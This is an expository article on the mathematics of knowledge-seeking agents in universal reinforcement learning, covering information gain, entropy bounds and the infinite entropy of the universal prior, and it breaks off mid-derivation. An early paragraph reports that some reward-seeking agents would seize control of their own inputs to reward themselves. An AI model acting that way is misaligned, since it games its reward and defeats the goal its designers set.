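# Bounded total information gain and the late-life behavior of knowledge-seeking agents

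## What a knowledge-seeking agent is and how it measures learning

A knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of an agent whose only goal is to learn which world it is in. It chooses the actions whose results it expects to learn the most from. The model comes from universal reinforcement learning, a branch of AI theory that asks how an ideal agent would behave if it could assume very little about its surroundings and had unlimited computing power. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) survey the main designs and run small versions of them in grid mazes. They stress that the designs are models of rational behavior, not practical algorithms. The designs are attractive because researchers can prove things about them.

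### From reward to learning

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives a numerical reward with each observation and tries to collect as much reward as it can. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a maximally intelligent agent, works this way. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because some "teacher" has to define its task by supplying the rewards. The later journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014), added that one can call this an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. A second complaint was that AIXI can settle into behavior that is worse than the best available. John Aslanides, in the thesis *AIXIjs* (2017), explains that this happens when the agent judges its current policy good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. Orseau's replacement aims only to explore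 its whole world optimally, so it has no conflict between exploring and exploiting what it knows.

Orseau gave another reason in a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He and Mark Ring had shown in 2011 that some reward-seeking agents would seize control of their own inputs and give themselves reward. A knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing by doing this, because it already knows whatever it might write into its input and so learns nothing from reading it back. Orseau suspected, but was not sure, that knowledge is the only non-trivial goal with this property.

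The argument holds only if the agent measures learning correctly, and the 2011 agent did so only in deterministic worlds, where each action has one result after a given history. It sought observations that it found hard to predict, so in a noisy world, as Orseau conceded to Muehlhauser, it might stare at a detuned television forever. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) therefore designed an agent for worlds that contain chance, called KL-KSA after the Kullback–Leibler divergence it uses to measure learning. They proved that it does not treat noise as information, that it avoids actions leading into inescapable traps, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Unlike the 2011 agent, KL-KSA is a knowledge-seeking agent in the strict sense of maximizing expected information gain.

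### Actions, environments and beliefs

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $e_t$ from its environment. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the record of everything before step $t$, and $h_{1:t}$ also includes step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each action after each history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each observation after each history and action. These probabilities cover actions the agent never takes and may depend on the whole past, so a candidate environment can be one in which a single wrong action permanently locks every door.

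The agent does not know its environment. It has a finite or countably infinite list $\mathcal{M}$ of candidates, and before the first step it gives each candidate $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, with the weights adding up to one. The theory assumes that the true environment, $\mu$, is on the list. This assumption is strong, but Orseau and colleagues make it easier to accept by concentrating on a huge list that contains every stochastic environment a computer program could generate. Their prior favors environments with short programs.

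To predict, the agent averages the candidates, each counted according to its current weight. The result is the Bayesian mixture $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi):

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

When the observation arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old weights into new ones, the posterior weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

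A candidate's weight doubles if it gave the observation twice the probability that the mixture did. If the candidate ruled the observation out, its weight drops to zero and never recovers. As Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Planning to Be Surprised*, only the observation that follows an action can change the weights, not the choice of action itself. The rule also implies that a candidate's posterior weight, averaged over the possible observations using the mixture's probabilities, equals its current weight. The agent therefore expects its beliefs to change, but not in any particular direction. Two of the arguments below depend on this property.

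### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The agent needs a number for how uncertain it is, and entropy supplies one:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu) \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

Commenges (2015), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, interprets the logarithm as a measure of surprise. Here it measures how surprising it would be for the agent to learn that $\nu$ is the true environment. The surprise is large if the agent thought $\nu$ was unlikely, and entropy is the average surprise. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the weight and highest, at $\log_2 n$ bits, when all $n$ candidates are equally likely.

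The other tool, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same possibilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

When outcomes follow $p$, the divergence is the average number of bits per outcome that a code designed for $q$ wastes. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

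For example, a machine holds a secret number from 0 to 7, and the agent acts by pressing the machine's buttons. There are eight candidate environments, one for each number, all equally likely, so the prior entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Each of the first three buttons reports a different binary digit of the number by lighting a lamp or leaving it dark. Whatever the first button reports, it eliminates four candidates. The weight of each remaining candidate rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and the entropy falls from 3 bits to 2. The second button halves the list again and the third leaves a single candidate, so each test yields 1 bit and no uncertainty remains. Pressing any of these buttons a second time yields no information.

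A fourth button lights the lamp only if the number is 7. With probability 1/8 the lamp lights and identifies the number, a gain of 3 bits. With probability 7/8 it stays dark and rules out one candidate, a gain of $\log_2(8/7)$, or about 0.19 bits. The average gain is about 0.54 bits, so an agent with one press left prefers a button that halves the list of candidates. A fifth button lights the lamp on the toss of a fair coin, whatever the number is. Its expected gain is zero because the result, though unpredictable, doesn't favor any candidate over another.

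### What the agent maximizes

KL-KSA rates a policy by how much it can expect to learn from following it. Jan Leike, in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states the definition of Orseau and colleagues for a finite horizon $m$, which means that the agent counts everything it will have learned by step $m$ and nothing after that. The value of policy $\pi$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

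$$V^{\pi,m}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h_{<t}).$$

The subscript IG stands for information gain. The symbol $\nu^\pi$ is the distribution over histories that results when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$, and $\xi^\pi$ is the corresponding distribution for the mixture. $\mathrm{KL}_m$ is the divergence between the two over everything that happens up to step $m$. For each policy, the agent measures how far each candidate's predictions depart from the average prediction, weights that divergence by how plausible the candidate now is, and adds up the results. It follows the policy with the highest total. A policy scores well when it leads to situations where plausible candidates make different predictions.

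This may not look like a definition of learning. An identity that Leike credits to Tor Lattimore connects the two: the value above equals the amount by which the agent expects its entropy to fall between now and step $m$. Aslanides derives the one-step case line by line in *AIXIjs*, and the argument is short. Leave out the history to save space, and write $w(\nu)$ for the weight before the observation $e$ and $w(\nu \mid e)$ for the weight after it. The expected fall in entropy is

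$$\sum_e \xi(e)\big[\mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w(\cdot \mid e))\big] = \sum_e \xi(e) \sum_\nu \big[w(\nu \mid e)\log_2 w(\nu \mid e) - w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)\big].$$

By Bayes' rule, $\xi(e)\,w(\nu \mid e)$ is the same as $w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$. Make that substitution in the first term. In the second term $\xi(e)$ can give way to $\nu(e)$, because the logarithm there does not depend on $e$ and both sets of probabilities sum to one. The two logarithms then combine:

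$$\sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_e \nu(e) \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid e)}{w(\nu)} = \sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_e \nu(e) \log_2 \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)} = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi).$$

The middle step uses Bayes' rule again. For a longer horizon, the full sequence of actions and observations up to step $m$ replaces $e$. The policy's action probabilities then appear in both $\nu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ and cancel in the ratio, so randomness that the agent introduces itself does not count as information gain.

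The weights in the last expression are conditioned on everything the agent has already seen, but not on the new observation. In their survey, Aslanides and colleagues write the weights as if they included the new observation, which the derivation rules out.

The result holds for the secret-number machine. For a button that reports a digit, four candidates give probability 1 to lit and the other four give probability 1 to dark, while the mixture gives each outcome probability 1/2. Each candidate's divergence from the mixture is therefore $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and so is the average. For the coin-toss button, every candidate agrees exactly with the mixture, so the average divergence is zero.

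Rating whole policies instead of single actions lets the agent plan. Suppose the machine's buttons sit behind a cover that takes one step to open. Opening it teaches the agent nothing, so an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to open it. With four steps left, though, opening the cover is the first move of a policy worth 3 bits. Sun and colleagues express this as a recursion, in which an action is worth its immediate expected gain plus the expected worth of the position it leads to.

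### Two ways to score a gain

One measure of how much an agent learned from an observation is the fall in entropy, $\mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w(\cdot \mid e))$, which is the score Aslanides and colleagues give KL-KSA. Sun and colleagues instead use the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, $\mathrm{KL}(w(\cdot \mid e) \,\|\, w)$. Both scores are 1 bit for the buttons that report a digit, but in general they differ.

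Commenges gives the example of an airliner with a one in a thousand chance of an engine fire. If there is a fire, the plane crashes with probability one half; otherwise it lands safely. Before looking out of the window, a passenger who knows these odds gives a crash a probability of 0.0005. The entropy of that belief is about 0.0062 bits, which Commenges reports as 0.0043 in natural-logarithm units.

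| What the passenger sees | Probability | Fall in entropy (bits) | Divergence of new beliefs from old (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fire | 0.999 | 0.0062 | 0.0007 |
| Fire | 0.001 | −0.9938 | 4.4833 |
| Average | | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |

Seeing flames makes the passenger far less certain about the outcome, so the first score records a loss of nearly one bit. The second records a large gain, because the passenger's beliefs have changed a lot. Both descriptions seem fair, and the two scores are always equal when averaged over everything the passenger might observe, weighted by how likely the passenger considers each observation.

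The proof starts from the fact that the entropy of the new beliefs equals $\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid e) \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\nu)}$ minus the divergence of the new beliefs from the old. The new weights in that sum average to the old ones over the possible observations, so the sum averages to the old entropy. The expected fall in entropy therefore equals the expected divergence. Information theorists call this value the mutual information between the environment and the observation, and it is commonly used outside the theory of universal agents. *Time-adaptive phase estimation* (2024) contains the same derivation for choosing measurements of an unknown angle, and *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) proves the equality for choosing which question to ask an expert.

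An agent that maximizes an expectation therefore takes the same actions under either score. The difference matters when adding up what the agent has learned over a single history. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands tails 80% of the time. The agent sees heads, then tails, so the probability it assigns to the first possibility rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then returns to 0.5. Scored as falls in entropy, the two gains are 0.28 and −0.28 bits, which sum to zero. Scored as divergences, they are 0.28 and 0.32 bits, which sum to 0.60 bits even though the agent's beliefs are back where they started.

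Falls in entropy always add up in this way because the intermediate entropies cancel, although some of the falls are negative. Divergences are never negative, but they add up only in expectation. Sun and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes and let a Bayesian learner estimate the probabilities. The sum of the one-step divergences climbed steadily, while the divergence of the learner's current beliefs from its original ones fluctuated, and the two grew far apart. A rising total of one-step divergences therefore does not prove that an agent is getting closer to the truth.

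With the secret-number machine, learning ends abruptly. After three presses only one candidate remains, the mixture matches it, and every policy has value zero, so the value function no longer favors any action. Learning rarely ends so cleanly in noisy worlds, where the weights move slowly toward the truth and the remaining gains can shrink for a very long time without reaching zero. An agent cannot expect to learn more in total than its starting uncertainty, so if that uncertainty is finite and its life is long, it will spend most of that life with almost nothing left to learn.

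## Why total expected learning cannot exceed the starting uncertainty

The expected information gain at each step is the expected fall in entropy, and each step starts from the entropy at which the previous one ended. Adding up the gains over the agent's whole life therefore cancels every entropy except the first and the last. The first is the prior entropy and the last cannot be negative, so the total expected gain cannot exceed the prior entropy, whatever policy the agent follows.

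### Adding up the gains

Fix a policy $\pi$ and write $H_t$ for the entropy of the agent's beliefs after $t$ steps, so that $H_0 = \mathrm{Ent}(w)$. Before step $t$ the agent knows $H_{t-1}$ but not $H_t$, which depends on an observation still to come. The expected gain from the step is

$$g_t = H_{t-1} - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[H_t \mid h_{<t}].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}$ denotes the average over all possible outcomes when the agent follows $\pi$ and observations are drawn from the mixture. The quantity $g_t$ is never negative because it also equals an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences.

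Now average both sides over all the histories that could lead up to step $t$. Averaging a conditional average gives the plain average, so $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[g_t] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[H_{t-1}] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[H_t]$. In the sum over steps 1 to $m$, each intermediate entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[g_t] = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[H_m] \le \mathrm{Ent}(w).$$

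The inequality holds because no weight exceeds one, so every term $w \log_2 \frac{1}{w}$ in an entropy is zero or more. The subtraction makes sense only if the prior entropy is finite, so we assume this for the rest of the section.

The argument does not depend on $m$. The sum never decreases as $m$ grows and never exceeds $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, so it converges to a finite value even for an agent that lives forever. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike credits this convergence result to Lattimore's *Theory of general reinforcement learning*. The same cancellation appears in *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026), which covers agents that repeatedly choose among a set of options and learn from the results.

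The coin from the previous section is equally likely to favor heads or tails by 80 to 20, so the prior entropy is 1 bit. The two columns below add up to 1 in every row.

| Tosses seen | Expected total gain (bits) | Expected entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.461 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 0.764 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, reach the limit by a different route, working candidate by candidate. They score each gain as the divergence of the new beliefs from the old. By Bayes' rule, $\xi^\pi(h)\,w(\nu \mid h)$ equals $w(\nu)\,\nu^\pi(h)$ for any history $h$, so they can replace an average over the mixture's histories by a weighted sum of averages, one for each candidate $\nu$:

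$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h_{1:t})}{w(\nu \mid h_{<t})}\Big] = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h_{1:t})}{w(\nu \mid h_{<t})}\Big].$$

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and in this product each numerator cancels the next denominator. All that survives is the final weight divided by the prior weight:

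$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h_{1:m})}{w(\nu)}\Big] \le \sum_{\nu} w(\nu) \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\nu)} = \mathrm{Ent}(w).$$

The agent's final weight on the true environment $\nu$ is at most one, so its belief in $\nu$ can rise by a factor of at most $1/w(\nu)$. The prior entropy is the average of the logarithms of these factors, so total expected learning cannot exceed it.

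### How many informative steps a life can hold

A finite total leaves room for only so many large gains. Choose a threshold $\varepsilon$, say 0.1 bits, and let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of steps in a life at which the expected gain $g_t$ exceeds it. Each of these steps adds more than $\varepsilon$ to the sum of the gains, and no other step subtracts anything, so $\varepsilon N_\varepsilon$ cannot exceed the sum. Taking the average over lives gives

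$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[N_\varepsilon] \le \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the biased coin and a threshold of 0.1 bits, the limit is an average of ten tosses. The expected gain from the next toss depends only on the difference between the number of heads and tails so far. It is 0.28 bits when the counts are equal, 0.18 when one leads by one and 0.07 when one leads by two. Only tosses made with a lead of zero or one exceed the threshold, and an endless life contains 3.75 of them on average. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its average), the limit of ten also means that the agent should assign a probability of at most one in ten to a life with 100 or more such tosses.

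The result limits the number of informative steps but not when they happen. Suppose a vault contains one bit of information and its time lock opens at step one million. The expected gain is one bit at that step and zero at every other step, so the remaining information stays at one bit until the lock opens. A long run of uninformative steps therefore does not mean that an agent has little left to learn.

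An agent that plans $m$ steps ahead considers the total information gain over those steps. Cohen and colleagues sort the starting times of these plans into $m$ groups so that plans in the same group never overlap. The gains in each group sum to at most the prior entropy, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, so the gains across all groups sum to at most $m\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. Under the policy the agent follows, the expected number of steps at which the expected gain over the next $m$ steps exceeds $\varepsilon$ bits is therefore at most $m\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)/\varepsilon$. The factor of $m$ arises because the same gain can be counted in up to $m$ overlapping plans.

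The speed of learning is also limited. The expected gain from an observation cannot exceed the observation's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a lamp that is either lit or dark. An agent with 3 bits to learn from such a lamp needs at least three steps and may need many more.

### What changes in the true environment

All these averages use the mixture's probabilities, so they describe what the agent itself should expect. An observer might instead want to know what will happen in the true environment $\mu$. The two are connected because $\mu$ is one of the candidates in the mixture. For every history $h$,

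$$\xi^{\pi}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu^{\pi}(h) \ge w(\mu)\, \mu^{\pi}(h),$$

since the sum contains the term for $\mu$ and the other terms are not negative. It follows that any non-negative quantity has an average in $\mu$ that is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times its average under the mixture. If the average payout of a lottery is 3 dollars and a certain ticket has one chance in eight, that ticket cannot pay more than 24 dollars. Applied to the gains and to the count of informative steps, this gives

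$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} g_t\Big] \le \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[N_\varepsilon] \le \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{\varepsilon\, w(\mu)}.$$

The argument works only for quantities that are never negative, so it uses $g_t$ rather than the actual falls in entropy. If the true environment is missing from the list, its weight is zero and the argument gives no limit.

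Each environment of the secret-number machine has weight 1/8, so the limit is 24 bits, although the agent always collects exactly 3. For richer lists of environments, the limit is usually too large to be useful as a number. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, which is not especially small for one that takes a fairly long program to describe, the limit is about $10^{30}$ times the prior entropy. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, analyze an agent that must learn about both its environment and how a human mentor acts. Their limit is the prior entropy divided by the product of the weights of the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

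The limit matters for long lives because it is finite. If $g_t$ had any chance of exceeding $\varepsilon$ infinitely often in $\mu$, the expected number of such steps would be infinite, which contradicts the second inequality. The expected gain per step therefore tends to zero with probability one in the true environment, as well as in the agent's own expectations. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for more practical agents that receive information gain as a bonus on top of their ordinary reward. The bonus converges to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how its environment works.

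### Entropy and attainable information

The agent may have no way of reaching the upper bound set by the prior entropy. Suppose there are two closed doors with a coin behind each, showing heads or tails, and opening one door permanently locks the other. The four possible arrangements of the coins are equally likely, so the prior entropy is 2 bits. The agent opens a door, sees a coin and gains 1 bit, but it can never find out what the other coin shows. The telescoping sum still holds, because the total gain of 1 bit equals the prior entropy of 2 bits minus the final entropy of 1 bit.

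The attainable information is the most that any policy can expect to collect:

$$\sup_{\pi} \lim_{m \to \infty} V^{\pi,m}_{\mathrm{IG}} = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \inf_{\pi} \lim_{m \to \infty} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[H_m].$$

The supremum and infimum are the best values that policies can reach or approach. The attainable information equals the prior entropy only if some policies can bring the expected final entropy arbitrarily close to zero. In the example with two doors, the attainable information is 1 bit. The remaining information is defined the same way, but starting from the agent's present beliefs instead of its prior.

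A particular agent may collect less than this. If there is one coin behind the left door and three behind the right, the prior entropy is 4 bits and an agent can gain at most 3. An agent that opens the left door gains only 1 bit. A knowledge-seeking agent that plans far enough ahead would open the right door.

The difference matters for deciding whether an agent is in late life. In the original example, opening one door halves the agent's entropy, which then never changes again. An observer who watched only the entropy would think the agent had half its learning ahead of it, but the agent can learn nothing more.

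A gap can also arise because some candidates are impossible to tell apart. Sun and colleagues give the example of an unknown number that affects observations only through its sign, so the agent can learn whether the number is positive or negative but nothing more. The opportunity to gather evidence may also run out. If the biased coin melts after a single toss, the attainable information is 0.28 bits, although the prior entropy is still 1 bit. Noise alone does not create a gap, because the expected entropy falls toward zero as long as the agent can keep tossing, as the table above shows.

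The limit can be much lower for an agent that wants to know only one feature of its environment. An observation reveals at least as much about the whole environment as about that feature, and the telescoping argument applies to the feature separately, so the agent cannot expect to learn more about it than the entropy of its initial beliefs about it. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* uses this kind of argument, where the feature is the rule for choosing the best option in each situation. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an agent needs to reach a given expected reward in a single choice. With eight actions to choose from, it never needs more than 3 bits, however complicated the environment is. This lower limit does not apply to a knowledge-seeking agent, because it values every distinction between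 environments equally, including those that would never affect a practical decision.

### An average over possible lives

In a single life, an agent can gain more information than its prior entropy. The biased coin gives a mild example. When gains are scored as divergences, a head and a tail in either order bring a total of 0.60 bits. In about one life in ten, the first four tosses consist of two such pairs. The gains then sum to 1.20 bits, although the prior entropy was 1 bit and the agent has returned to its prior beliefs. The limit still holds because it applies to the average over all lives, and the agent gains less in others.

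The excess can be far larger. Suppose that an agent gives probability 0.99 to one environment, its favorite, and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over $2^{100}$ others. The entropy of these beliefs is

$$0.99 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.99} + 0.01 \log_2\!\big(100 \cdot 2^{100}\big) \approx 0.014 + 1.066 = 1.08 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose also that the next observation will show whether the favorite is true, and that later observations can identify the true environment among the others. With probability 0.99, the observation confirms the favorite and there is nothing more to learn. With probability 0.01, it rules out the favorite and leaves $2^{100}$ equally likely candidates, so the agent's entropy rises to 100 bits. The expected gain from this observation is only 0.08 bits. The other 1 bit of expected learning comes from the 1% chance that the agent will go on to learn 100 bits from later observations.

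Suppose the agent began with all the candidates equally likely, and so with 100 bits of entropy, and holds these beliefs late in its life, when about 1% of that entropy is left. If an observation then refutes the most likely candidate, the agent is back at 100 bits, with as much to learn as at the start. Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the value of a knowledge-seeking policy can change by any amount in one step, and can rise as well as fall. For an agent that seeks rewards between 0 and 1, the corresponding change is never more than 1.

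The agent's present entropy limits the probability of such a jump. Suppose the agent stops as soon as its entropy reaches some level $K$. Because the agent never expects its entropy to rise, its average entropy at the moment of stopping cannot exceed its present entropy. If the entropy reaches $K$ with probability $p$, that average is at least $pK$, so $p$ is at most the present entropy divided by $K$. An agent with 1.08 bits of entropy should therefore assign a probability of at most 1.08% to its entropy ever reaching 100 bits. In the example, the probability is 1%. The same reasoning applies to the remaining information, which the agent also never expects to rise. An agent in late life can be fairly confident that it will stay there, but this confidence may be misplaced if its beliefs are wrong.

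The amount an agent can learn from one particular history has a separate upper bound. *On the reconstruction limits of complex networks* (2025), a study of how well data can reveal a network's structure, proves that the divergence of the new beliefs from the prior is at most their cross-entropy. Here, the cross-entropy is $\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h) \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\nu)}$, the average surprise of the candidates, weighted by the new beliefs. If the agent ends up certain of one of the $2^{100}$ unlikely environments, the cross-entropy is 106.6 bits. Averaged over all histories, it equals the prior entropy, which is 1.08 bits in this example.

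### How far belief in the truth can rise

The factor $1/w(\mu)$ is very large when the true environment seemed unlikely at first. Two other quantities have a much smaller limit, the logarithm of that factor. One is the growth of the agent's belief in the true environment. The weight of $\mu$ starts at $w(\mu)$ and can never exceed one, so its logarithm can rise by at most $\log_2 \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$. For example, an environment with a starting weight of $2^{-100}$ can gain at most 100 bits of support.

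The other quantity is the agent's total prediction error. At each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of $\mu$ by $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) / \xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. When observations come from $\mu$, the average logarithm of this ratio is the divergence between the true probabilities and the agent's predictions. The logarithms add up over time, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid h_{<t}a_t) \,\|\, \xi(\cdot \mid h_{<t}a_t)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\log_2 \frac{w(\mu \mid h_{1:m})}{w(\mu)}\Big] \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

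On average, a bit of prediction error does not recur, because the observations that expose it also raise the agent's belief in the truth. This limit on error does not depend on the prior entropy, so it holds even when that entropy is infinite.

Suppose that the world is deterministic, that there are two possible observations, and that the agent always bets on the one it considers more likely. When it loses, it had given the actual observation a probability of at most one half, while $\mu$ gave it probability one. The weight of $\mu$ therefore at least doubles with each lost bet, which can happen at most $\log_2 \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$ times. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* contains the corresponding result for Solomonoff's prior, a mixture over computer programs that favors short ones. A predictor using this prior makes no more errors on a binary sequence than the length in bits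 of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Leike also points out that the bound allows the predictor to be wrong every time over a stretch shorter than the program.

The limit on total expected gain in $\mu$ involves $1/w(\mu)$, although a logarithm is enough for prediction error, because $g_t$ includes gains that the agent expects only from giving weight to false candidates. Suppose the favorite in the earlier example instead has weight 0.98, the true environment $\mu$ has weight 0.01, and $2^{100}$ others share the last 0.01. The first observation refutes the favorite and the second identifies $\mu$. Before the second observation, $\mu$ has probability one half and the others share the rest, so the entropy is 51 bits and the agent expects to gain all of it. The observation only doubles its belief in $\mu$, a gain of 1 bit when scored as a divergence. The *expected* gains in this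 life sum to about 51 bits, against a limit of 116 bits from the factor $1/w(\mu)$. The *actual* gains, scored the same way, sum to $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. No limit proportional to the logarithm and independent of the other candidates could hold for the expected gains, since adding more unlikely candidates would raise them further.

The limit on prediction error covers only the actions that the agent takes. If it does nothing but press the button that lights a lamp at random, it predicts perfectly from the start and never learns the secret number. To say something about other actions, one has to use the remaining information. Write $R(h)$ for the remaining information after history $h$. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of divergences, one of which belongs to $\mu$, and no policy is worth more than $R(h)$. So for every policy $\pi$ and every horizon $m$,

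$$\mathrm{KL}_m(\mu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h) \le \frac{R(h)}{w(\mu \mid h)}.$$

When little information remains, the agent's predictions are therefore accurate for every plan it could follow from then on, including plans it will never try, provided it gives the truth enough weight.

The weight on the true environment $\mu$ can fall for a while if early observations are misleading, but Cohen and colleagues prove that in the true environment it stays above some positive level with probability one. Their proof uses the reciprocal of the weight, $1/w(\mu \mid h)$. An observation $e$ multiplies the reciprocal by $\xi(e)/\mu(e)$ and occurs with probability $\mu(e)$, so the average multiplier is the sum of $\xi(e)over the observations that $\mu$ allows, which is at most one. Since the reciprocal never rises on average, the stopping argument used above for entropy applies to it too, and it shows that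 the chance of the weight ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%.

The agent cannot use this inequality to check its own accuracy, because it does not know which candidate is $\mu$ and therefore which weight to divide by. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter make the same point about their agent, which cannot determine the factor that connects its expected gain to its prediction error. For example, an agent that puts 0.99 on a favorite and spreads the rest evenly over $2^{100}$ alternatives has 1.08 bits of uncertainty remaining. It will make almost no further errors if the favorite is true, but its predictions are wrong by more than 100 bits if one of the alternatives is true, even though its beliefs and remaining uncertainty are the same in both cases.

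## When the bound is infinite or out of reach

The bound on total information gain is useful only if the prior has finite entropy. KL-KSA works with any countable set of environments and any prior, but the Solomonoff-based prior that Orseau and colleagues focused on has infinite entropy.

### Why the universal prior has infinite entropy

Let $K(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment $\nu$ on some fixed reference machine. This length is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$. The universal prior, in the form that Leike and Hutter (2015) use in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, is

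$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. Programs on the reference machine mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another, and the weights therefore sum to at most one. Dividing each weight by the sum gives a probability.

Weights can add up to one and still have infinite entropy. Baccetti and Visser's *Infinite Shannon entropy* (2012) traces this to small amounts of probability spread over infinitely many possibilities. Its simplest example has weights proportional to $1/(n (\ln n)^2)$ for $n = 3, 4, 5, \ldots$ These weights have a finite sum, but entropy multiplies each one by its surprise, which grows roughly as $\ln n$. The resulting terms are roughly proportional to $1/(n \ln n)$, and their sum is infinite.

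The universal prior also has infinite entropy. Tadaki (2008) proved this by contradiction in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, for the version that covers finite strings of bits. Suppose that $K(s)\,2^{-K(s)}$, summed over all strings $s$, had a finite total $d$. Dividing each term by $d$ would then give another prior that a program can approximate from below. The universal prior, multiplied by some constant $b$, is at least as large as any such prior, so $K(s)\,2^{-K(s)}/d$ could never exceed $b\,2^{-K(s)}$. No string would then need a program longer than $bd$ bits, which is false.

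For environments, a direct count gives the result. Take any string of $n$ bits that ends in 1, and consider the environment that ignores the agent's actions, shows the bits of the string one after another and then shows 0 forever. There are $2^{n-1}$ of these environments for each $n$, all different. A program for one of them needs the $n$ bits themselves, about $2\log_2 n$ bits to mark where the string ends, and some fixed number $c$ of bits for instructions. An environment whose shortest program has $k$ bits adds $k\,2^{-k}$ to the entropy, and this quantity falls as $k$ grows, so the strings of length $n$ together add at least

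$$2^{n-1} \cdot n \cdot 2^{-(n + 2\log_2 n + c)} = \frac{2^{-(c+1)}}{n}.$$

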